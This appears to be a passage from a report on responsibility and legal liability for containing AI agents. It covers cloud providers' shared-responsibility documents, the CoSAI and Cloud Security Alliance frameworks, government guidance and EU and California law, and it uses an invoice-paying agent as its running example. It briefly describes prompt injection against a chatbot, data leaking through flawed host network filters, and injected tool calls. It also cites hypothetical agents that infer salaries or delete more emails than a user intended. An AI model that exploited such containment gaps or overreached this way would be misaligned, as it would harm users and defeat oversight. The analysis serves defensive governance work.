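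The newsletter essay *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, also older than Green's, defends sandboxing on different grounds. It defines a sandbox as "a falsifiable claim", which lets people trust a specification instead of the agent. On this view, OpenAI's specification was at fault for leaving agents a shared place to write. That seems fair for a package cache, which doesn't need to carry messages between agents. The argument is less convincing for email, which exists to carry messages, because no specification can reliably separate a harmful sentence from a useful one.

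Green therefore seems right about agents that exchange free text, however strong their sandboxes are. But many agents don't need free text. The invoice agent could answer suppliers by choosing from a few fixed replies, such as a request for a missing order number. Hidden instructions in a bill might still mislead it, but it couldn't pass them on by email.

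## How do providers and industry frameworks divide responsibility for containment?

Only Vercel could repair the flaw that AIR found in Vercel's network filter. Cloud providers publish documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers, and in May and June 2026 two industry bodies proposed divisions for AI agents. Most of these documents are clear about who must repair a control that the host already runs. They give much less guidance on a missing control that the invoice agent needs and only the host could add.

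### The shared responsibility model

A shared responsibility model, written by a provider or industry body, sets out which security duties belong to the provider and which to the customer. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the cloud industry's usual formula. AWS is responsible for security "of the cloud", meaning the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in the cloud". The customer's share depends on the service.

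The provider takes on more responsibility as it runs more of the stack, from a rented virtual machine to Lambda to a managed agent platform. At each step, the customer has less to do but can also change less.

The industry names three points along this scale: infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents machines; platform as a service, where the host runs the customer's code; and software as a service, where the customer subscribes to a finished application. The industry group CoSAI uses these categories to divide responsibility for the text that an agent's model receives. It assigns the instructions that govern tool calls to the customer under infrastructure as a service, to the agent platform's provider under platform as a service, and to the application's developer under software as a service. The customer is responsible for what users type in all three. A company that subscribes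 to an invoice agent would therefore be responsible for the bills it feeds in, and the software firm would be responsible for how the agent decides which tool to call.

This approach is fair as long as each party is responsible only for what it can control. A customer that leaves a storage folder public could have made it private, and the provider could not have known that the folder was meant to be private. The approach works less well when a customer is responsible for something it has no setting to control.

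### AWS and the inside of the microVM

For AgentCore Runtime, AWS says it is responsible for the hardware-level isolation of each microVM, kernel patches, the network infrastructure and the service's availability. It also patches the programming language's runtime if the developer uploads code without a container image. The customer is responsible for the agent's code and the packages it uses, access policies, network settings, the commands that run in a session, and the record of which user each session belongs to, as well as for preventing prompt injection.

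AWS also says that customers are responsible for everything that runs inside the microVM, including any interaction with the platform server that AWS installs there. Customers are therefore responsible for how their agents use a component they did not choose. AWS justifies this by saying that misuse of the server can affect only the current session. That limit would protect other customers, but not the client whose invoices are in that session.

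It is also unclear who would be responsible for a flaw in the server's own code. The word "interactions" suggests that the customer is responsible for what the agent does with the server and AWS for how the server works. That split would be sensible, but AWS's list doesn't state it explicitly.

The ineffective file permissions on AgentCore's persistent storage are a harder case because only AWS could change them. Yet if the invoice agent alters its list of approved suppliers, it does so inside the microVM, where AWS makes the customer responsible. The developer can keep the list elsewhere, but only after learning that the permissions don't work.

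The division changes when AWS also runs the harness. AWS's *Security and access controls* makes the company responsible for the managed harness's code, including checks on the structure of each request but not its meaning. The customer has to validate input, choose trustworthy sources for skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that the harness loads), and control who may change the model's settings. AWS passes some of these settings on unchanged and warns that a caller who can edit them could redirect the agent's requests to another server. A developer who lets suppliers or employees send requests to the invoice agent should therefore remove such settings first.

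On AWS's AgentCore, whoever writes the harness is responsible for rejecting tool calls that did not come from the model. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that AWS's own harness had failed to check for this. Customers could filter requests before they reached the harness, but only AWS could correct the harness's code. AWS now states that its harness rejects tool calls that a caller inserts into the last message of a request. Developers who write their own harness don't get this protection, and AWS tells them to build the check themselves.

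Customers who move AgentCore to machines in their own account take on more responsibility, including for whatever an agent does there as root. But AWS keeps some of its powers. It says the role it uses to delete and clean up resources is exempt from the restrictions that a customer's organisation sets for its accounts.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google Cloud publishes a general list of responsibilities for its Agent Platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, and monitors the platform for security incidents. Customers manage access, secure and monitor the applications they run there, and report incidents to Google where necessary. They must also comply with the laws that apply to their business, which Google says they know best. The list does not mention tool calls, approvals or stopping an agent, so a developer who wants an approval step before each payment can't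 tell from it who should provide that step.

In its security guide for companies, OpenAI writes that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". When a provider operates the platform and the harness, responsibility for service security, tenant isolation and infrastructure "often shifts" to that provider. The company using the agent still decides who may start it, which data it may use, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action.

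The guide is most precise about credentials. If a platform stores the payments key, it has to protect the key and enforce the access rules. The company has to limit what the key can do and check that the limits work. So if the invoice agent's key leaks from OpenAI's vault and can pay any amount to anyone, OpenAI has failed to protect the key, the company has failed to limit it, and both failures could contribute to the same loss.

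OpenAI says that responsibility for service security "often" shifts, but does not explain when it would not. It also does not reconcile this with its statement that the deployer remains responsible for the outcome. A deployer might have to answer to a supplier for a wrong payment even if the platform's isolation caused it. This may be what OpenAI intends, since an unpaid supplier deals with the deployer and has no relationship with OpenAI. The guide also says that customers may be unable to see parts of the infrastructure, and advises them to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

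Anthropic divides responsibility in the most detail for self-hosted sandboxes. In every environment, it secures the parts it operates, such as the session queue and the separation between tenants. A customer who self-hosts is responsible for the sandbox and everything in it. Anthropic also lists what it cannot do for these customers, such as enforce rules on how long their machines keep data. It lacks the necessary access, so responsibility again falls to the customer, who controls the machines.

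The division of responsibility that Anthropic described to the US standards agency NIST is harder to apply to Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that model developers have more to do to make models resist attacks, and described sandboxing, least-privilege access, monitoring and audit logs as practices for deployers. But on Claude Managed Agents with a cloud sandbox, Anthropic runs the sandbox and stores the event history. A deployer can choose a stricter network setting or read the history, but can't use a different kind of sandbox without moving it off Anthropic's machines.

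Anthropic's essay for a general audience, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, assigns even less responsibility. It divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and explains that a weakness in any of them can defeat a well-trained model. It accurately says that security depends on choices by every party involved, but it doesn't name an owner for each component. After a wrong payment, the software firm and the host would not be able to tell from the essay which of them had to act.

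### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

CoSAI's framework, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model) and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. This is meant to prevent what CoSAI describes as the usual argument after an incident, in which the model's provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

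The framework borrows its terms from the charts companies use to divide up work on a project. In these charts, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. Others may support the work or have no part in it.

CoSAI also describes eight roles, including the provider of an agent platform or framework, which supplies the software that lets agents plan and use tools. CoSAI makes this provider responsible for sandboxing and primarily responsible for safety controls on tool execution. The application developer has a supporting responsibility for the same safety controls.

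CoSAI's role descriptions assign hosts more responsibility than most hosts' own documents do. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API, for example, describes no approval step for the tools that OpenAI runs. OpenAI's guide makes the deployer responsible for deciding when a payment needs approval, but CoSAI's role descriptions seem to make OpenAI mainly responsible for providing a way to enforce that decision.

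### Where CoSAI's tables conflict

Other parts of the framework point to a different party. The table compares what CoSAI writes about four matters.

| Matter | In one place | In another place |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controls | The agent platform has primary responsibility for controls on tool execution | The application developer is accountable for "application safety systems", and the platform only supports |
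| A way for people to stop or override the agent | The application developer must build it | The provider of an agent platform supplies it |
| The agent's behaviour | Each component has exactly one accountable party | The developer and the agent platform share accountability at the two highest levels of autonomy |
| An application on rented machines | The customer owns it, with no default controls from the provider | The provider owns and operates it |

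The entries on safety controls can be reconciled, because CoSAI says elsewhere that agent platforms should implement a permissions framework while developers design the access boundaries. The platform would then build the mechanism and the developer would write the rules. For the invoice agent, OpenAI or AWS would provide a way to hold a tool call, and the developer would decide that payments above €1,000 must wait.

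But CoSAI does not define "application safety systems" precisely enough to confirm this reading. *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong*, CoSAI's shorter explanation of the framework, lists safety systems among the developer's duties and calls those duties distinct from the platform's. The ambiguity matters little where the platform has a permission system, since both parties can do their part. Where the platform lacks one, as with file permissions on AgentCore's storage, CoSAI's role descriptions suggest that AWS is responsible, while its table on applications suggests that the developer is.

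CoSAI requires that people be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent, and its example schedule allows about 10 seconds to halt one after a safety violation. A developer could not meet that target on an ordinary Lambda function, because there is generally no way to end a call already running. CoSAI makes providers of agent platforms responsible for supplying override mechanisms, but it classes Lambda as a general-purpose platform to which customers add AI, so AWS may not have this duty for Lambda.

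CoSAI assigns accountability by an agent's level of autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5 that it adapted from one for self-driving cars. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts every action, and the organisation using the system is mainly accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or watches the agent work, accountability moves to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, where people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the agent platform.

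A reasonable case for sharing responsibility is that when nobody reviews individual actions, the platform's monitoring and boundaries have to do much of what a human reviewer would have done. But two accountable parties can blame each other, and CoSAI wrote the framework to prevent that.

The invoice agent's large payments resemble level 2 and its small ones level 4. If accountability depended on the level of each payment, the developer alone would be accountable for a mistaken payment of €5,000 but would share accountability with the platform for one of €50. CoSAI tells organisations to classify each agent as a whole, so the company would have to choose one level, and the higher one again seems right. At level 5, CoSAI also advises organisations to require contract clauses that make the platform's provider accountable for decisions that cross from one business area into another.

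The contradictory entries on rented machines are probably an editing mistake. A later table makes the customer responsible for the application, which is the usual arrangement. But CoSAI recommends adding responsibility tables to contracts with vendors, and a company that copied the table with the contradictory entries would have a contract naming two owners for the same application.

### CoSAI's example of a chatbot that leaks data

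CoSAI applies the framework to a customer service chatbot with access to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot reveals personal information. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The model's provider answers for how easily the model follows injected instructions, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud or AI platform's provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping tenants apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
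- The application developer answers for safeguards in the application, checks on input, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could use, and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI argues that this replaces the question of whose fault the leak was with two better ones: which layers' controls failed, and who must repair each. The example supports the argument because every party could have applied a control. The developer could have restricted the chatbot to the record of the customer it was talking to, and the organisation could have kept unneeded personal data out of the database.

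However, the example leaves out the agent platform, to which CoSAI gives primary responsibility for safety controls on tool execution. If the chatbot ran on a managed agent platform, the host's harness might carry out the database lookup, which is a tool call. If the platform let the developer limit the query to one customer's record and the developer forgot to do so, the developer would clearly be accountable. But if the platform had no such setting and the database could not enforce the limit either, CoSAI's role descriptions would suggest that the platform was accountable, while its example would still suggest that the developer was.

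Responsibility is easier to assign when a control exists but fails. If the chatbot's data had left through the name lookups that BeyondTrust found in AWS's Code Interpreter, the developer would have chosen the right setting, but AWS's filter would have failed. CoSAI makes the platform provider accountable for infrastructure protections, and a network filter on the host surely counts as one.

CoSAI's questions are least helpful when no control has failed. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic imagines an agent that has no access to a company's personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information, all of which it was allowed to read. Another agent is told to delete last month's emails and all those from a particular person. It deletes both groups, when the user may have meant only that person's emails from last month. Anthropic points out that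 NIST's standard definition of a security incident depends on someone acting without lawful authority, and these agents arguably had that authority. Under CoSAI's scheme, the organisation would probably be responsible in the salary case, because it decided which documents the agent could read. That seems harsh, since few people would have foreseen what those documents reveal together.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner

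The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards for cloud services, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on 22 June 2026. Agent 3SRM builds on an earlier list that divides 247 control objectives for AI systems among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the orchestration service provider, the application provider and the customer. Agent 3SRM maps these assignments onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and identifies duties that the earlier division missed.

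It also introduces the Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". For the invoice agent, this would most likely be the company whose money the agent spends. Even if the company hired a software firm to build the agent and AWS to host it, the company would still be accountable for every payment.

The rule addresses a problem that grows as agents hand work to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent, run by another firm, to look up a supplier's bank account, and that agent consults a third. If the account turns out to be wrong, three firms could each say they only passed on what they received. The Cloud Security Alliance defines chains of accountability for such delegation, and the Agent Owner remains accountable at the top. Under CoSAI's framework, accountability is shared at high levels of autonomy, so no single party has an equivalent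 role.

A fixed owner has a reason to ask questions before the agent starts work. A finance director who knows she will answer for every payment is more likely to ask how the agent can be stopped. But the Agent Owner may also have the least power over the technology. She can't patch a kernel at AWS or add an approval step to OpenAI's platform, though she can choose a different host, reduce the agent's authority or decide not to use the agent.

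Hosts still have duties under the rule. The 247 control objectives have their own owners, so a host can be responsible for a control while the Agent Owner is accountable for what the agent did. OpenAI's guide similarly leaves the deployer responsible for the outcome and shifts responsibility for service security towards the platform's operator.

### Government guidance in 2026

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its advice on designing agents is mainly for developers. Its advice on deploying and operating them, which includes isolation, safe default settings and monitoring, is mainly for vendors and operators, but developers should make sure their applications can support these measures.

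The agencies therefore expect vendors to take part in containment, and developers and deployers can cite this expectation when they ask a host for a missing control. But the agencies address vendors and operators together, without saying which of them should do what. They recommend isolating agents in environments that cannot write to the logs. On AgentCore, AWS can protect the records it keeps itself, but the developer has to protect the harness's log. The agencies also recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, which an operator can do only as far as the host permits.

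The agencies also worry that nobody may be able to establish what went wrong. In one of their examples, several agents work together on tasks such as approving payments, and a series of decisions that each looked reasonable leads to an error. Fragmented logs make it hard to identify the cause or assign responsibility. The invoice agent has this problem even when it works alone, because the host, the developer and the payments service each keep part of the record.

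The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their own policies. Like the Cloud Security Alliance, they want a named owner before deployment, but they let each organisation choose who that is. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive information. An invoice agent that pays bills by itself would probably not qualify. One that drafts payments for a person to release comes closer, although the bills may still be confidential.

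NIST has so far collected views but has not assigned duties. In January, it asked developers, deployers and researchers how to limit and monitor an agent's access in the environment where it runs, and said that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Respondents thought that established security principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

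Many respondents to NIST's request for information asked for controls that hosts now remove or restrict. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent requests included a layer that enforces policy by fixed rules, separate identities for agents, credentials with narrow permissions, and monitoring that allows people to undo an agent's actions. A standard that describes these controls would help developers compare hosts. To settle who is responsible, it would also have to specify which controls a host should provide when its customers cannot add them.

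### When only the host can apply the control

The table applies each document to two situations. In the first, the host operates a control and it fails, as Vercel's filter did. In the second, the agent needs a control that only the host could add, but the host has never offered it.

| Document | The host's control fails | The host does not offer the control |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, for AgentCore | AWS, for isolation, kernel patches and its own harness code | The customer, for anything inside the microVM |
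| Google Cloud, for Agent Platform | Google, for infrastructure and platform | No clear answer; the customer secures its application |
| OpenAI, company guide | Usually the platform's operator | No duty to add it; the deployer answers for the outcome |
| Anthropic, for self-hosted sandboxes | Anthropic, for the parts it runs | Rarely arises in the sandbox, because the customer controls it |
| CoSAI | The provider of the platform or agent platform | The agent platform in the role descriptions, the developer in the table on applications |
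| Cloud Security Alliance | The role that owns the control objective | The Agent Owner answers for the agent's actions, whoever owns the control |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Vendors and operators together | Vendors and operators together |

The documents largely agree that a host that runs a network filter, kernel or credential vault must repair it when it fails, and no provider claims otherwise. This responsibility covers the most technical part of containment, which few customers could manage alone.

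Providers and industry frameworks disagree about responsibility for missing controls, and mostly leave customers to deal with the consequences. CoSAI's role descriptions come closest to requiring a host to build something. The providers' silence is understandable, since a duty to supply every control a customer might need would have no limit. An isolate service, for example, can't reasonably be expected to provide a Linux kernel. But a host could close much narrower gaps, such as file permissions that appear to work but don't, or a call that nobody can stop, or at least warn about them prominently.

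None of these documents specifies what happens to a party that neglects its duties. CoSAI explicitly leaves consequences and compensation to law and contracts. Its adoption plan has companies look for unassigned duties in the first week and write responsibility tables into their vendor contracts in the next phase. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a table with AWS, but the software firm that built the invoice agent will more likely have to accept AWS's terms. The firm therefore needs to look for missing controls before it chooses a host.

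## Who is liable in law when containment fails?

Suppose the developer has set the invoice agent's network rules correctly, but the host's filter fails and the agent's Python code sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The supplier and the company that deployed the agent may both want compensation. Regulators may ask whether each company met its security duties. At least one of the companies may also have to report the leak, possibly within a day. Compensation, security duties and reporting fall under different laws, which can make different companies responsible.

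A host's published division of security duties does not decide whether the supplier gets compensation. AWS and its customer can agree on who does what, but two companies can't normally waive the claim of a third party that never accepted their agreement. The document may still be useful as evidence, because a host that has accepted responsibility for its network filter in writing would struggle to argue in court that its customer should have repaired it.

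### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly includes software, whether installed or used through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand.

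EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. An agent already on sale stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change, such as a major software update, is substantial enough to make it a new product.

Many countries seem likely to miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had draft laws. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't use the directive against a private company and has to rely on the older national law, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

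### Is the host's runtime part of the product?

The directive does not apply to services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without the service and the product's manufacturer controls its integration. The host's runtime seems to fit this definition, because the invoice agent can't run without it and the developer chose to build on it. The directive might therefore cover the runtime even if the host argues that it only provides a service.

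The network filter is a harder case because the agent could still pay bills without it. A claimant could argue that keeping data in is one of the agent's functions, or that the filter is software and therefore a component in its own right. The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so. No court has yet had to decide how any of this applies to a host's filter.

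If the filter is a component, both the developer and the host are liable for its defects. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other under national law. An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the companies owe. The host can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or the developer's instructions, which would matter if the developer had left the network open.

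A browser such as Chrome, by contrast, does not become part of a developer's product merely because the developer's extension works in it. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consenting to it. Google would therefore be liable for a defect in Chrome, and the developer for a defect in the extension.

Developers who build their own sandbox from open-source software take on more of the risk. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If a volunteer project's sandbox failed inside the invoice agent, an injured person could claim compensation from the software firm but not from the volunteers.

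### Missing controls, warnings and evidence

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The lack of a certain control therefore doesn't necessarily make a host's product defective, and a safer competing product doesn't prove a defect either. AgentCore's file permissions appear to work but have no effect, which would probably be easier to challenge in court than the lack of a control. AWS documents the limitation, but under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

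Customers can rarely inspect a host's systems, which would normally make a defect hard to prove. Under the directive, however, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that their claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies can try to rebut both presumptions.

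Manufacturers normally escape liability for defects that appear after a sale. They lose this defence if they still control the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of one needed for safety. A host updates its own filter continuously, so it could rarely use this defence. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this second defence.

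### Why the supplier can't use the directive

Even so, the directive would give the supplier nothing for the leaked bank details. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. The directive excludes purely financial losses and privacy violations, and treats a data leak as distinct from the destruction of data.

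ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that lose money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for the money the agent loses.

The result would be different for a household version of the agent. If a flaw in the host's isolation let a stranger delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, as long as they had no free backup. They would not be compensated if the same flaw leaked their bank details.

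### Compensation under data protection law

If the supplier is an individual, such as a self-employed plumber, their best claim under EU legislation is probably under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A limited company's account details are not normally personal data.

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. The deployer would be the controller, the software firm that runs the agent would be a processor, and the host would usually be a processor working for that firm. All three have to secure the data. Individuals can claim compensation from a company that has broken its duties, and the company avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

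In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a data leak from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a data controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. It also accepted that a person's fear of their data being misused can count as damage. A deployer that blamed the host's filter would therefore still have to show that choosing this host and relying on this filter were reasonable. Records of the harmless network checks described earlier would help.

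### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. It covers remote data processing only if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software for it or had someone else do so on its behalf. The Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

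Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026. Under that guidance, the law covers software only if users receive it and operate it on their side, for example by installing it, so software that they only access remotely is usually not covered.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies therefore depends largely on how the software firm supplies the invoice agent. The Act probably does not apply if customers only open a website. It does apply if they install a desktop program or browser extension, and it may then cover the firm's own server code too. It would normally still not cover the host's kernel and network filter, because the firm did not design them. The Act also covers a browser or coding agent that people download, so its maker has duties that the operator of a serverless platform may not have.

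Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. They include checking the security of components from other companies, so a firm within the law's scope can't ignore a weak component just because another company wrote it.

Another EU law, NIS2, requires medium-sized and larger cloud hosts to manage security risks. Regulators can enforce it, but it does not entitle the supplier to compensation when a filter fails.

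### Reporting the leak

Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

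Under the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller must generally notify the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. NIS2 sets similar deadlines for significant incidents at cloud providers.

Chatzitheodorou points out in *Four clocks, one incident* that a data centre is often the first to know about an incident. It has duties under NIS2 and usually the GDPR, but none under the Cyber Resilience Act for the devices whose back-end systems it hosts. Similarly, the invoice agent's deployer has a duty to report that starts when it learns of the leak, but it may depend on the host to tell it about the leak and explain what happened. A contract should therefore require the host to report incidents to its customers within a fixed number of hours.

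### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and deployers of AI systems, among others. Its strictest rules, which cover "high-risk" systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

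An agent that pays business suppliers is probably not high-risk. The sensitive fields include employment, education and access to essential services, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also mentions credit assessment. The agent might be high-risk if it also decided which consumers could pay in instalments.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the companies that supply the system's tools, services or components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a runtime counts as one of these components, which is not certain, a developer would have a legal basis for requesting some of the evidence that hosts can now withhold. But the rule would not help the developer of an ordinary invoice agent, which is not high-risk, and its application to high-risk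 systems has been postponed.

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine but does not itself entitle the supplier to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

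### Negligence and AB 316 in the United States

American claims about failed containment would mostly rest on state law. In California, people and companies are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The supplier would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused its loss. A host that knew about a flaw in its filter and did not disclose it would be easier to accuse of carelessness than one that had tested the filter and found no flaws.

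The supplier's bigger problem may be that its losses are purely financial. Negligence law in California and many other states generally doesn't compensate such losses unless the parties had a special relationship, and a supplier has usually never dealt with its customer's hosting company.

California also has a law specifically about AI, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

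In the failed-filter case, AB 316 would stop the deployer and the software firm from blaming the agent's independent choice, but both could still blame the host's filter. A host that only rented out a runtime might argue that AB 316 does not apply to it, since a network filter is not AI. A managed platform that supplies the model and runs the harness could hardly make that argument. In either case, AB 316 only removes a defence, so the supplier still has to prove the rest of its claim.

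### Liability caps in hosting contracts

Liability between a host and its customer usually depends more on their contract than on any of these laws. In 2025, AWS's customer agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms both excluded liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and capped most other liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. AWS counted only payments for the service that had caused the loss. Companies revise these terms, so a developer needs to read the version that governs its own account.

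If the software firm paid $6,000 for hosting in the year before the leak and its clients claimed $200,000, the firm could recover at most $6,000 from the host under a cap of this kind. American courts generally enforce caps between businesses, though California does not let a contract limit damages for wilful injury.

The EU's product liability directive forbids contractual limits on what a company owes an injured person, but not on what two companies owe each other. If a defective runtime caused harm that the directive covers, the software firm might therefore have to pay the injured person in full even though its contract capped what it could recover from the host. The directive lets a larger manufacturer agree not to recover such costs from a small software maker, but this protects small firms that supply a component, not those that build on a large host's platform.

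Companies that offer agents can also leave losses with their own customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The European Commission has published standard clauses for cloud contracts, but they are not binding, so a small firm still has to persuade its host to accept them.

### What courts have decided

The best-known decision about an AI system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

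The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada supports the view that a deployer is liable for what its agent tells people. It doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. It also doesn't settle whether hosts are liable, because Moffatt brought the claim only against the airline and nobody argued that a runtime or filter had failed.

In the United States, customers sued both Capital One and Amazon after a hacker took data that the bank had stored with Amazon Web Services. The parties settled for $190 million in 2022, so no court decided at trial whether Amazon was also liable. Settlements like this may be one reason the law on hosts remains undeveloped.

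### The failed filter, company by company

The table shows how these rules apply to the leaked bank details if the deployer pays the software firm for the agent, the firm pays the host, and users reach the agent through a website.

| Question | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the supplier? | The deployer, if it promised to keep the details confidential; for an individual, any company that broke its GDPR duties | The deployer, if it promised confidentiality; a negligence claim for purely financial loss is difficult |
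| Who compensates the deployer? | The software firm, which can then claim from the host, with the caps in each contract | Same |
| Who had security duties? | The host under NIS2, and all three companies under the GDPR if the details are personal data | Each company under its contracts, and under the ordinary-care rule where it owes a duty |
| Who must report the leak? | The host under NIS2 if the incident is significant; the deployer under the GDPR if the details are personal data | Possibly nobody, since the state's breach law generally covers an account number only with a code or password that gives access |

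The supplier will probably claim first against the deployer, because it knows the deployer and may have a contract with it. The deployer can then claim against the software firm, and the firm against the host. Only the host could have repaired the filter, but it is last in this chain, and its liability cap may protect it from most of the cost.

If the software firm had left the network open, the host's filter would have worked as configured. The deployer would then have a much stronger claim against the firm, and the firm would have little to claim from the host. If the host had never offered a filter, it would probably not have broken any promise in its contract. A court could instead ask why the firm ran an agent with confidential data on a platform that could not limit the agent's connections. The firm's lack of control over the kernel would not excuse that choice.

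The software firm has the most to gain from addressing liability before an incident. It can cap its liability to clients at an amount it can afford, keep evidence that it tested the filter, and check whether its insurance covers a host's failure. Reed Smith advises companies to review their cyber and product liability cover before the new EU rules apply, and to check how their supplier contracts divide responsibility for security updates.

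## Who should be responsible for a control the developer could not apply?

A host's liability cap can leave the software firm with most of a loss that only the host could have prevented. Lawyers, economists and ethicists disagree about whether the firm should bear it. Responsibility could fall on whoever controlled the machine, whoever chose to deploy the agent, whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, or everyone who contributed to it.

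"Responsibility" also has several meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation. For a missing control, it helps to separate the duty to prevent a leak from the duty to pay for one. For example, an insurer pays for fire damage it had no duty to prevent.

The leak of the supplier's bank details could happen in at least three ways. In the missing-filter case, the host offers no way to limit where an agent connects and states this in its documentation. In the unused-filter case, the host offers a list of permitted destinations, but the list is off by default and the developer never turned it on. In the failed-filter case, the developer turned the list on, but it failed without an error message.

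### Responsibility follows control

The argument from control starts from the premise that whoever can prevent a harm has a duty to do so. Only the host can add or repair a filter on its network, so by this argument the host has a duty to do both.

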